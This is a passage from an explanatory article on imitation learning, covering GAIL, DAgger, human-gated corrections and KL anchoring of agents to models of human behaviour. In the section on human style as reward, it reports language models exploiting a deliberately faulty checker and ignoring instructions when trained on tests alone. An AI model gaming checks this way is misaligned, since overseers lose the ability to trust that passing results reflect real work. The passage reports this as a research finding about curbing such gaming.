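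The bias can also make GAIL look better than it is. In many tests with simulated walking robots, the episode ends when the robot falls, so any positive reward teaches it to stay upright. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of the method. On tasks where episodes vary in length, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared once the end of the episode had its own learned reward.

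The effect may be smaller in some tasks. In *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) rewarded agents with the output of an untrained discriminator. Of their five simulated robots, only a one-legged hopper benefited from the bias.

### Few recordings, much simulation

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They used between 1 and 25 recordings for most tasks and between 80 and 240 for the humanoid. Ho and Ermon's average scores include the following:

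| Simulated task | Recordings | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| One-legged hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reaching arm | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reaching arm | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

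GAIL matched the demonstrator on several tasks where the clone failed. The reaching arm was the exception, where GAIL with four recordings did worse than a random policy, which scored −43.

These results are weak evidence about imitating people, because the demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison also put behaviour cloning at a disadvantage. To make the task harder, Ho and Ermon kept only one step in twenty, which left about 50 pairs in each recording. Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete.

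GAIL needs little human data but a lot of simulation. Four recordings contain about 200 state-action pairs, while training used 25 million simulated pairs on the cheetah task (500 rounds of 50,000) and 75 million on the humanoid. The demonstrators had needed about as much practice to learn the tasks from the true reward. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the amount of simulation by a factor of ten on average by storing the agent's earlier experience and training both networks on it repeatedly. The method still needs a simulator good enough to practise in, and a simulated junction also needs other drivers who react to the agent.

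### How the discriminator goes wrong

GAIL trains two networks against each other, so what each must learn keeps changing. If the discriminator becomes too accurate, it assigns a D near 1 to almost everything the agent does. An action with D = 0.99 then earns a reward of 0.01 and one with D = 0.999 earns 0.001, so the agent gets little indication of which was closer to human behaviour.

Most remedies weaken the discriminator. Programmers can switch off some of its units at random during training, penalise outputs that change sharply with the input, or make it learn more slowly. When Orsini and colleagues trained without the usual safeguards inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. The easier walking tasks needed no safeguards, but the humanoid and a simulated hand needed them. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation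 Learning* (2025) instead uses a language model to search for better formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward.

A discriminator that barely separates the two sources doesn't help either. *KlaskTron-IL*, which reported on clones in a simulated table game, also describes a GAIL agent that trained without numerical problems but settled into passive play near the centre. The discriminator had learned that good players keep their peg close to the ball. But when the researchers varied only that distance, its estimated probability that the play came from a recorded player moved between 0.50 and 0.52. GAIL's usual formula converts those probabilities into rewards of 0.69 and 0.73.

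The cause is uncertain, but the discriminator may have relied mostly on speed. The recorded player never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second, while the agent could reach 1.0 and did so on almost every step.

Irrelevant details become a bigger problem as the agent improves. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) collected 100 demonstrations of people steering a simulated robot arm and trained agents from camera images. At first, a discriminator can distinguish the agent from people by its clumsiness. Once the agent lifts the block as people do, the only differences left are accidental, such as the shade of the gripper or the starting positions of the blocks, so the reward depends on things the agent cannot change.

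When the researchers added two blocks that played no part in the task, the discriminator memorised the starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, and the agent failed. The discriminator mostly classified 25 new human demonstrations as "agent". The agent did much better when the researchers started its episodes from the recorded positions, which made starting positions useless for telling it apart from the humans.

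The remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode, before anything relevant to the task has happened. Any difference between people and the agent in these frames must be irrelevant, so training penalises the discriminator for telling them apart better than chance. The program also cuts the agent's episodes short once they start to look successful, so that success remains a sign of human behaviour. With these changes and random image distortions, the agent scored about 180 out of 200 when the extra blocks were present. It scored about 30 without the early-frame penalty and about 10 without the distortions.

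Recordings of people are also harder to imitate than recordings of trained agents. Orsini and colleagues used both kinds for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The discriminator memorised accidental details more easily with the human recordings. It also worked better with them when it was smaller, learned more slowly and did not receive the actions.

People sometimes paused to think and chose when to stop, whereas every run by the agent lasted exactly 200 steps, so the agent may have been unable to match them exactly. GAIL's original reward worked best with the human recordings, but a different formula worked best with recordings of trained agents. The researchers suspect that the original reward works better with human recordings because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never becomes infinite, even if the agent visits a state that no person did. Two tasks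 are too few to confirm this explanation, but the results cast doubt on conclusions drawn only from artificial demonstrators.

GAIL also makes errors when demonstrators follow different strategies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that it tends to blend the strategies into behaviour that no demonstrator showed. In theory, though, matching the visits would preserve a split such as 60% going and 40% waiting.

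Even an exact match in how often the agent and people visit each state-action pair does not capture the order of events, so a discriminator, like a behaviour-cloned policy, may need a short history as input to detect how long a car has waited.

### Training with both losses

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon suggested to reduce the amount of simulation needed, works poorly. Orsini and colleagues found that the cloned policy usually got worse at once, because the untrained discriminator gave it meaningless rewards, and that the overall gain was very small. In Jena and colleagues' tests on the hopper, GAIL scored 3,036 on its own but only 14 when it started from a cloned policy, which is no better than taking random actions.

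Jena and colleagues instead train on both losses at once:

L = α · L_BC + (1 − α) · L_GAIL,

where L_BC is the usual cloning loss and L_GAIL is the policy's loss under the discriminator's reward. The weight α starts near 1 and halves every ten rounds, so after 50 rounds cloning counts for only about 3%. The clone's loss gives the policy a direction while the discriminator is still unreliable. The discriminator also gets more realistic behaviour to learn from early on. Later, GAIL's reward teaches the policy about the states it reaches itself.

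With this schedule, the hopper scored 3,554, close to the demonstrator's 3,593. A four-legged robot scored 3,942, against 2,733 for GAIL alone and 2,967 for cloning alone. On the other three robots, the final score was about the same as GAIL's or slightly better, and learning was faster throughout. Each method was trained only three times.

Unexpectedly, the agents still did better than ordinary clones when the discriminator never learned, with α fixed at 0.5 and meaningless rewards. The researchers attribute this to behaviour in unfamiliar states, where a clone can give high probability to the wrong action. They argue that training with meaningless rewards made the policy act more randomly in those states, while the cloning loss kept it close to the demonstrator elsewhere.

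### Human style as part of the reward

Pure imitation gives an agent no reason to do anything that people did not do in the recordings. To combine human style with a goal, developers add the discriminator's reward to an ordinary one:

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style.

Most of this work concerns body movement. Motion capture records the positions of a person's joints over time but not the forces that moved them, so behaviour cloning has no actions to copy. GAIL can work without recorded actions if the discriminator receives only states, or pairs of successive states.

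Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, taught a simulated humanoid to walk from less than 30 seconds of human data. In a failed first attempt, the discriminator received every joint angle, and the humanoid's arms jerked unnaturally. The walk was much better when the discriminator received only overall velocities and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. For getting up off the ground, the team added a small task reward for having the head at standing height. Many of the trained policies got up reliably, but some then repeatedly fell over and got up again.

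Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, made the combination a standard method, called adversarial motion priors. Training pushes the discriminator's score D towards 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the agent's. The style reward is

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²],

so a score of 1 earns 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75 and a score of −1 earns nothing. This avoids the very flat regions of the usual loss. Peng and colleagues also penalised the discriminator for reacting sharply to small changes in the recorded movements, which they found crucial for stable training.

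The discriminator does not receive the goal, so the same recordings can serve several tasks, including some that nobody recorded. A character given a task reward for hitting a target learned to walk up to it and punch it, without a planner to choose between the two movements. Peng and colleagues gave the style and task rewards equal weight throughout. Training each policy took 100 to 300 million simulated steps, or about 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

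Researchers still find the right weights largely by hand. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies the method to handling objects, sets the balance manually before training. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) used human motion capture to train a humanoid robot with decorative shells to walk. The robot needed separate rewards for smooth joint movement and for protecting the shells, and removing any group of rewards made the results worse.

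A style reward that ignores the goal also gives a movement the same score whether or not it suits the situation. To address this, *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) divides 90 clips of people dodging into four groups by direction and trains a discriminator on each. The reward comes from the discriminator for the direction in which the robot needs to escape.

The same idea now works for text. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix faulty programs, using 22,000 repairs written by people. They multiplied the two rewards instead of adding them, so a repair that passes its tests gets a reward equal to the estimated probability that a person wrote it, while one that fails gets zero. Multiplying removes the need to choose weights and prevents the model from making up for a wrong answer with good style.

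Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the repairs stayed about as small as human ones. A model trained only on the tests reached similar accuracy but rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. A model trained only on the discriminator's reward made small changes but became no more accurate.

In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, adding a reward based on human examples also discouraged cheating. The model trained with both rewards raised its true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while the model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the fault. Damani and colleagues chose the discriminator's input for each task to keep it from relying on superficial features. For example, they gave it a compressed description of a story instead of the full text.

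In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) replace the discriminator with a generative model that learns human movement in advance and then stays fixed. They object that a discriminator has to be retrained with every new policy, needs the full set of recordings each time, and produces a score without showing which movement would have been better. During the agent's training, the program takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, adds noise, and uses the model to turn the result into a similar but more human movement. The closer the robot's movement was to this corrected version, the higher the reward.

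A fixed model cannot adapt if the agent learns to exploit its errors, but developers can inspect the corrected movement to see which movements earn a high reward. The model can also use information about the task. In tennis, the model received the target and the time until the ball arrived, and a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes, which it then played on a real humanoid robot. Agents trained on the task reward alone, or with a model that lacked this information, did not learn both.

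## What is oracle learning, and who plays the oracle?

GAIL's reward indicates how human-like an action was, but not what a person would have done instead. Oracle learning gets this information by querying an oracle during training.

The name "oracle learning" is not settled, and it comes from separate research on making neural networks smaller. Textbooks usually present the idea through its best-known algorithm, DAgger, which Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* as an interactive extension of behaviour cloning.

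### Two origins of the idea

Menke (2002), in *Artificial Neural Network Simplification Through Oracle Learning*, considers a phone that has to recognise spoken digits. The most accurate network has 800 hidden units, but the phone has room for only 100. Menke trains the large network, uses it to label as much unlabelled speech as possible, then trains the small network on those labels. On spoken digits, small networks trained this way made about 15% fewer errors than networks of the same size trained directly, and kept 99.6% of the large network's accuracy. Most researchers now call this distillation.

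The small network learns from all of the oracle's output values, not just its top answer. This is useful for imitating people. A recorded driver supplies one action, but a human model can answer "go 60%, wait 40%". The loss in state s is then

−Σ p(a | s) · ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the possible actions, p is the oracle's probability and π is the agent's. It is lowest when the two match. One such answer can replace the labels of many drivers, provided the human model is right.

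In *Improving Machine Learning Through Oracle Learning* (Menke, 2007), the oracle can also represent human experts, and the model learns to approximate them. The method suits cases where an oracle is easier to obtain than to use in the finished product.

The other origin is interactive imitation learning, in which the learner can question an expert during training. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues call such experts oracles in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023). Menke's 2002 examples came from a fixed pool of real data, whereas in interactive imitation the learner's behaviour determines which states need labels. Combining the two gives a working definition of oracle learning as training an agent on an oracle's answers in the states the agent visits.

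### DAgger step by step

DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The oracle does the task, and training fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions. This round is ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The policy does the task. The oracle gives its own action for every state the policy reaches, but the policy stays in control.
3. The program adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
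4. Training fits a new policy to the whole pool, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, the developers keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

Suppose the car at the junction drifts towards the kerb on its right. The oracle labels this state "steer left", but the car keeps drifting. The oracle also labels the worse states that follow, so the next policy trains on examples of how to get back. Pooling the data keeps that policy accurate in the states that earlier policies visited, which training on the latest round alone might not do.

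Ross and colleagues tried this with a human oracle in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. For each image, a person gave the correct joystick position, and a simple linear controller learned to predict it. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Extra laps of the person's own driving did not reduce how often a behaviour-cloned controller fell off, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. At five images per second, 15 rounds take about 50 minutes to label.

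In Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of any move. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy cloned from its play had no examples of what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the planner labelled those states, and later policies learned to escape. They travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 units long.

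The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the planner also took some of the actions during data collection, starting with half in the second round and halving its share each round after that. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner freed Mario from places where the early policies would have stayed stuck and produced thousands of nearly identical examples.

### Why the error grows linearly

A clone's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger can avoid this because it aims for a low error rate ε in the policy's own states. To derive the bound, imagine that the policy controls the first t steps of a run and the oracle finishes it. Extending the policy's control by one step changes the result only if the two would act differently at that step. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the oracle takes over afterwards, the extra step costs at most u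 times the probability of a disagreement. Adding this up over all T steps gives

J(policy) ≤ J(oracle) + uεT.

With u = 3 and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 3 over 100 steps and 6 over 200. But if the agent cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than behaviour cloning's. Linear growth therefore depends on the task and on the oracle knowing how to recover from the agent's mistakes.

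The error rate in the policy's own states is hard to control because those states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues solve this using a result about *no-regret* learners, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If ε_N is that best policy's average error over the states visited in all N rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies has an error close to ε_N in its own states. That policy's extra cost is at most about uε_N·T plus a constant.

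Ignoring logarithmic factors, this guarantee needs about uT rounds if each has unlimited data, or about u²T² if each has only a few runs. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This assumption fits the linear policies in the two games but not neural networks.

Some policy must also be able to match the oracle closely, or ε_N stays high however long training lasts. The Mario planner, for example, could use information that was not on the screen. The benefit comes from these extra conditions, so the theorem is consistent with Foster and colleagues' finding that questioning an expert has no advantage in general.

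The guarantee compares the agent only with its oracle. If the cost counts disagreements between them, u is at most 1, and the agent behaves much like the oracle in the states it reaches. Whether that behaviour is human-like depends on the oracle.

### People, planners and human models

| Oracle | Cost per answer | Availability | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live person | High, since each label takes someone's time | Only while the person is present | Real human judgement, though labelling can differ from acting |
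| Planner or stronger agent | Computing time, which can be large for a planner | Any state it can simulate or was trained to handle | Usually low, since it aims for the best result |
| Learned human model | Very low once the recordings exist | Any state | High near the recordings, unknown elsewhere |

A live person is the best source of information about people, but can't label data as fast as reinforcement learning produces it. GAIL's cheetah task used 25 million simulated state-action pairs. At five labels per second, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to label that many. The labels may also differ from the person's normal behaviour. When someone labels a drifting car, the wheel they turn has no effect, so they can't adjust their steering to the car's response.

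A planner can answer as many queries as needed and is often right, but an agent that learns from it will also copy how it behaves. If the planner reverses across a junction because that is equally fast, so will the agent. Most projects that need millions of human-like answers therefore have to use a model of human behaviour as the oracle.

### Outside the recordings

A human model can answer in any state, but its answers are informative about people only in states similar to those in its recordings. If the car stands sideways in the junction and no recorded driver was in that position, the network still outputs probabilities, but they depend on how it happened to generalise from other states. A second network that fits the recordings equally well might give the opposite answer. Querying the model repeatedly in such states produces more labels but no new information about people, whereas asking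 a person even once would provide some.

This is a serious weakness because unfamiliar states are the reason for using an oracle. DAgger can still train the agent to match the human model in those states, but if the model can't recover from them, the agent won't learn to either.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) used behaviour cloning to train models of human players in a cooperative cooking game, with about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout. The models sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, without changing the state of the game. An agent that used such a model as its oracle would learn to repeat the same action in those situations.

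Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki (2022), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation*, tested a version of DAgger whose oracle was itself a clone trained on the original recordings. They expected little from it because the clone had learned from incomplete data. The agents had to find a cave in Minecraft. The ordinary clone got stuck for very long periods in 14 of 20 test games. The DAgger agent had many short collisions but far fewer long ones. It also received 75 extra passes of training, which may account for some of the improvement.

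Reward can help where the human model's answers are only guesses. *TGRL* (2023) notes that an agent that only imitates can't do better than its teacher, and may do worse if the teacher relies on information the agent lacks. Its algorithm therefore trains the agent on both the teacher's answers and the reward. It also trains a second agent on reward alone, and gives the teacher more weight when the first agent is doing better. With a human oracle, though, the agent learns whatever earns reward where the oracle is guessing, and that may not be what a person would do. Another way to combine the two is to train on reward with a KL penalty for departing from the human model.

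### Better players can be worse teachers

A better-performing oracle is not always more useful. Liu and colleagues' algorithm estimates how much reward each oracle would earn from a given state, and learns from an oracle only where that estimate is higher than what the agent could expect to earn itself. To collect data for the estimates, the agent acts up to a random point, and then the most promising policy takes over. Five networks make each estimate, and if their outputs differ too much, the algorithm ignores the oracle in that state and uses the agent's own estimate.

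On a simulated running task, the agent did better with a mediocre oracle than with a near-optimal one. Liu and colleagues explain that the algorithm first learns to estimate an oracle's performance from that oracle's own runs. A near-optimal oracle rarely gets into the bad states that a beginner reaches, so the estimates for those states are inaccurate, whereas a mediocre oracle visits more of them. The problem was therefore the estimates, not necessarily the better oracle's actions. The result comes from a single task, with an oracle that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning.

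Two earlier papers support the general idea. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) argues that a weaker agent may give better advice because it has more experience of uncommon states. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), six trained agents advised beginners in a game with a lot of randomness. The agent with the lowest score was almost as good a teacher as a much better player. Teachers whose scores varied less, relative to their average, tended to teach better.

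None of these teachers was a person, but the same reasoning should apply to models trained on human play. A model trained only on expert play has few examples of trouble to learn from. Recordings of ordinary players include more mistakes and more attempts to recover, so a model trained on them may be a better oracle for an agent that is still clumsy, even if it plays worse than the expert model.

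### How much advice does an agent need?

In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) compared human advice with advice from an idealised program they call the oracle. The agent had to cross a 12-by-12 grid representing a frozen lake, where about a fifth of the squares were holes. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for falling into a hole, so its total over 10,000 attempts was the number of successful crossings.

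The adviser rated squares once, before training, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ratings changed the agent's initial probabilities of moving onto those squares. The program rated either all 144 squares or only the holes and the goal, which made up about 20% of the grid. The person could rate only about 14 or 7 squares (10% or 5%), but chose which ones.

The researchers also varied how much weight they gave the advice, using an uncertainty setting u. At u = 0 the advice counts fully, and at u = 1 it has no effect. With u = 0.5, for example, a rating of −2 lowers the probability of stepping onto a hole from 0.25 to 0.16.

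They repeated the experiment in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025). Each score below is an average over 30 runs:

| Experiment | u | Program, 100% | Program, 20% | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
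| 2025 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 2025 | 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 2025 | 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |

Without advice, the agent succeeded 607 times in the first experiment and 698 times in the second.

In 2024, at u = 0.2, the person who rated 10% of the squares slightly outperformed the program that rated all of them, but in 2025 the program was clearly better at the same setting. A more reliable result is that, when the advice counted fully, ratings for about 14 well-chosen squares helped nearly as much as ratings for all 144.

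The program's fixed rules may explain part of this. They gave a low rating to any safe square with several holes beside it, even if the best route passed through that square, whereas a person could see the whole route. Advice also helped much less as uncertainty rose. In 2025, the difference between advised and unadvised agents was no longer statistically significant at u = 0.6 or above.

We can learn little about people in general from these experiments. The human adviser in 2025 was one of the researchers and knew the entire map. The adviser also gave the advice before the agent had moved, and so could not respond to the agent's actual mistakes.

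### Corrections from a person who takes over

Yue and colleagues' game-playing model learned partly from corrections recorded when a person took over. Learning this way is called *human-gated* training, and its best-known version is HG-DAgger. It needs far fewer labels than DAgger, and the person feels the effect of each action. It is also safer on a real robot, because in ordinary DAgger the robot carries out its own action even when the oracle tells it to stop.

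*DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this method for a robot that folds clothes. The person guides the robot back to a state from which it can continue, then returns control. As the policy improves, the person intervenes less often, so the rate of intervention shows whether more corrections are needed. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), adding corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

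The main drawback is the human attention required. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that HG-DAgger needs someone to watch each robot constantly. Its alternative calls a person only when the forces on the robot differ from those it predicted, so one person can supervise several robots. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model of task progress to decide when to call for help. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of switching control between robot and person.

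Corrections can also have too little influence. In the Minecraft study, HG-DAgger's corrections enlarged the dataset by only about 10%, and Malato and colleagues argue that the original recordings keep the policy close to its old behaviour. Their method trains the agent on each correction immediately, then discards the correction. With a similar amount of extra data, this agent got stuck less than the one trained with HG-DAgger. It turned almost completely around when it reached a wall and walked on, as the human expert did. The researchers judged it the most human-like of the four agents from video, without using independent judges. Training on isolated corrections could make an agent forget earlier skills, although they saw no sign of this.

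The timing of a correction affects what the agent learns from it. If a person steps in after an error, the recording starts with a recovery movement. When such recordings make up a large share of the data, the agent may make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, address this by showing the person what the robot is about to do. The robot plans 1.5 seconds of movement at a time and updates the plan every half second. A headset displays the planned path in the real workspace, and the person takes over if it looks wrong. During the takeover, the policy keeps making plans without carrying them out. This produces pairs of movements that start from the same state: the plan the person rejected, A⁻, and the movement that the robot made instead, A⁺. Training then adds the following term to the usual imitation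 loss:

−ln σ(β · [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]),

where ℓ is the policy's imitation loss for a movement, β sets how sharply the two losses are compared, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The term is 0.69 when the policy fits both movements equally well, and falls towards 0 as it comes to favour the correction.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on real robot tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five episodes of corrections in each condition, average success rose from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. These gains combine the effects of earlier corrections and the new loss. In a separate comparison, agents trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as agents trained on late ones. But early corrections contain fewer examples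 of recovery, so an agent that still makes mistakes may also need some late corrections.

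## How can a model of human behaviour restrain a reward-trained agent?

An agent that only copies an oracle also copies its bad guesses. *Anchoring* adds a reward, so that the agent can depart from the human model where departing pays. Developers train the human model by behaviour cloning and then freeze its weights, which makes it the *anchor*. They then train a separate policy to maximise

expected reward − λ · (divergence between agent and anchor).

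The divergence is averaged over the states the agent itself visits, and λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for departing from the anchor. With λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large λ the agent copies the anchor.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of action probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)],

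which is 0 when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes the result, so there are two possible penalties, and they restrain an agent in different ways.

### The direction of the penalty

Suppose the car has stopped at the junction. The anchor gives yielding a probability of 0.70, creeping forward 0.25, going 0.05 and reversing 0. Some possible agents would pay the following penalties, before multiplying by λ:

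| What the agent does | KL(agent‖anchor) | KL(anchor‖agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the anchor | 0 | 0 |
| Yields 98%, creeps 1%, goes 1% | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Always yields | 0.36 | infinite |
| Always goes | 3.00 | infinite |
| Reverses 10%, otherwise copies the anchor | infinite | 0.11 |

KL(agent‖anchor) weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so it penalises the agent for doing things that people rarely do. The penalty for always yielding is small because most people yield. KL(anchor‖agent) weights each action by how often the anchor takes it, so it penalises the agent for giving up things that people do. Its penalty for the reversing is very small because the agent still does everything else in nearly the human proportions.

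The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these effects mode seeking and mode covering. Mode seeking, under KL(agent‖anchor), lets an agent settle on one common human behaviour, while mode covering, under KL(anchor‖agent), makes it keep them all. *TMPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a policy can collapse onto a single behaviour without penalty under KL(agent‖anchor). The terms for the abandoned actions are all zero, but the total divergence still rises, to 0.36 in the example.

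Neural networks normally give every action at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty can be large but not infinite. If the anchor gave reversing a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that always reversed would receive a penalty of 13.8. The choice of KL direction matters less when the penalty is small. By Pinsker's inequality, an action's probability can differ from the anchor's by at most √(KL/2) in either direction. A divergence of 0.02 in some state therefore allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points, which may still be too much if the action is dangerous.

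KL(anchor‖agent) also has a close connection to oracle learning. If τ is the anchor and π the agent, it equals

Σ τ(a) · ln τ(a) − Σ τ(a) · ln π(a).

The anchor is frozen, so training can change only the second part, which is the same as the loss for learning from an oracle's probabilities. An agent given this penalty in the states it visits is doing oracle learning while earning a reward.

When an agent has only a few hundred possible actions, a program can add up every term of the penalty. Language models choose among tens of thousands of word fragments, so developers often estimate the penalty from the fragment the model produced. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that one such estimate has the right average value for KL(agent‖anchor), but that differentiating it in the usual way trains the model on the opposite direction, KL(anchor‖agent), instead.

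### What the best anchored policy does

For a single decision, the penalty KL(agent‖anchor) leads to a simple formula. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / τ(a)].

Adding a tiny amount of probability to action a changes this total at the rate

Q(a) − λ · ln[π(a) / τ(a)] − λ.

At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

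π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same formula and shows that the best policy is unique: any other policy falls short of it by λ times its KL divergence from it.

In the junction example, suppose going is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the anchor's 0.05 for going by e, which gives 0.136. The other actions still total 0.95, so the agent goes with probability 0.136 / 1.086, or about 12.5%. With λ = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the agent goes 89% of the time.

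| λ | Yield | Creep | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 23.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 18.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 3.0% | 88.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

Yielding stays 2.8 times as likely as creeping in every row, the same proportion as in human behaviour, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Only the ratio of value to λ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A λ from one project is therefore a poor guide to choosing λ for another with a different reward.

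If the anchor, the model of human behaviour, gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it, however valuable it is, because the action's value can only scale the anchor's probability. An anchor cloned from a few recordings may give almost no probability to a useful action because nobody took it in those recordings, and it may be just as wrongly certain in states the recordings don't cover.

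The penalty KL(anchor‖agent) has a different best policy. The same reasoning gives

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (μ − Q(a)),

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example the agent goes 22% of the time with λ = 1 and 81% with λ = 0.2, so the results are broadly similar. They differ sharply if the anchor never goes. With λ = 0.2, the agent would then still go 80% of the time, and divide the other 20% between yielding and creeping in the human proportions. With this penalty, the reward can teach the agent things that no recorded person did.

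### Anchored search in chess and Go

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent from 2019, was trained with a KL penalty for departing from a cloned policy. Its developers used the penalty to help it explore and to preserve a variety of strategies. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to make agents play more like people.

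Cloned game players are often weaker than the people they imitate. A version of the chess model Maia, cloned from players rated 1900 to 1999, plays clearly below that level except in very fast games. Unlike strong players, a clone picks its move without calculating what might follow.

Jacob and colleagues therefore added *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position, it favours moves that have led to good results and moves to which the human model gives high probability, and it gradually tries moves it has rarely explored. Earlier researchers had shown that this procedure approximately maximises value minus a KL(anchor‖agent) penalty. A single setting, c, controls the weight of the human model, so the restraint needs no further training.

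Searching 50 continuations per move at c = 2 raised Maia's accuracy in predicting the moves of 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3%. With a weaker anchor (c = 0.5), accuracy fell to 52.4%. For players rated 1100, the best gain was only 0.2 points, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. In Go, search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. The standard errors were about 0.1 points, so most of these gains are real, though small.

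The searching versions were also much stronger, winning more than 85% of games against the plain clone. Up to a point, looking ahead therefore makes an agent both stronger and more human. But Sogliuzzo and colleagues' search on champion players cut accuracy heavily, and earlier work with Maia also found that search did harm. Jacob and colleagues attribute their different result to the settings, because the earlier work used those of a standard chess engine.

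### Diplomacy, where partners matter

Chess has one winner, so an agent can play well regardless of what its opponent expects. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move simultaneously and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, but they also have to cooperate, for example by using one player's unit to support another's attack. In the "no-press" version, they have to do this without talking. An agent trained only against copies of itself can develop conventions that people don't share.

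Tree search doesn't work when players move at the same time, so Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL. On each turn, a human model proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a second network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program then plays out the turn many times in simulation. After each round, it updates the average value Q of each action against what the others did, and sets each player's policy in proportion to

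exp[(Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)],

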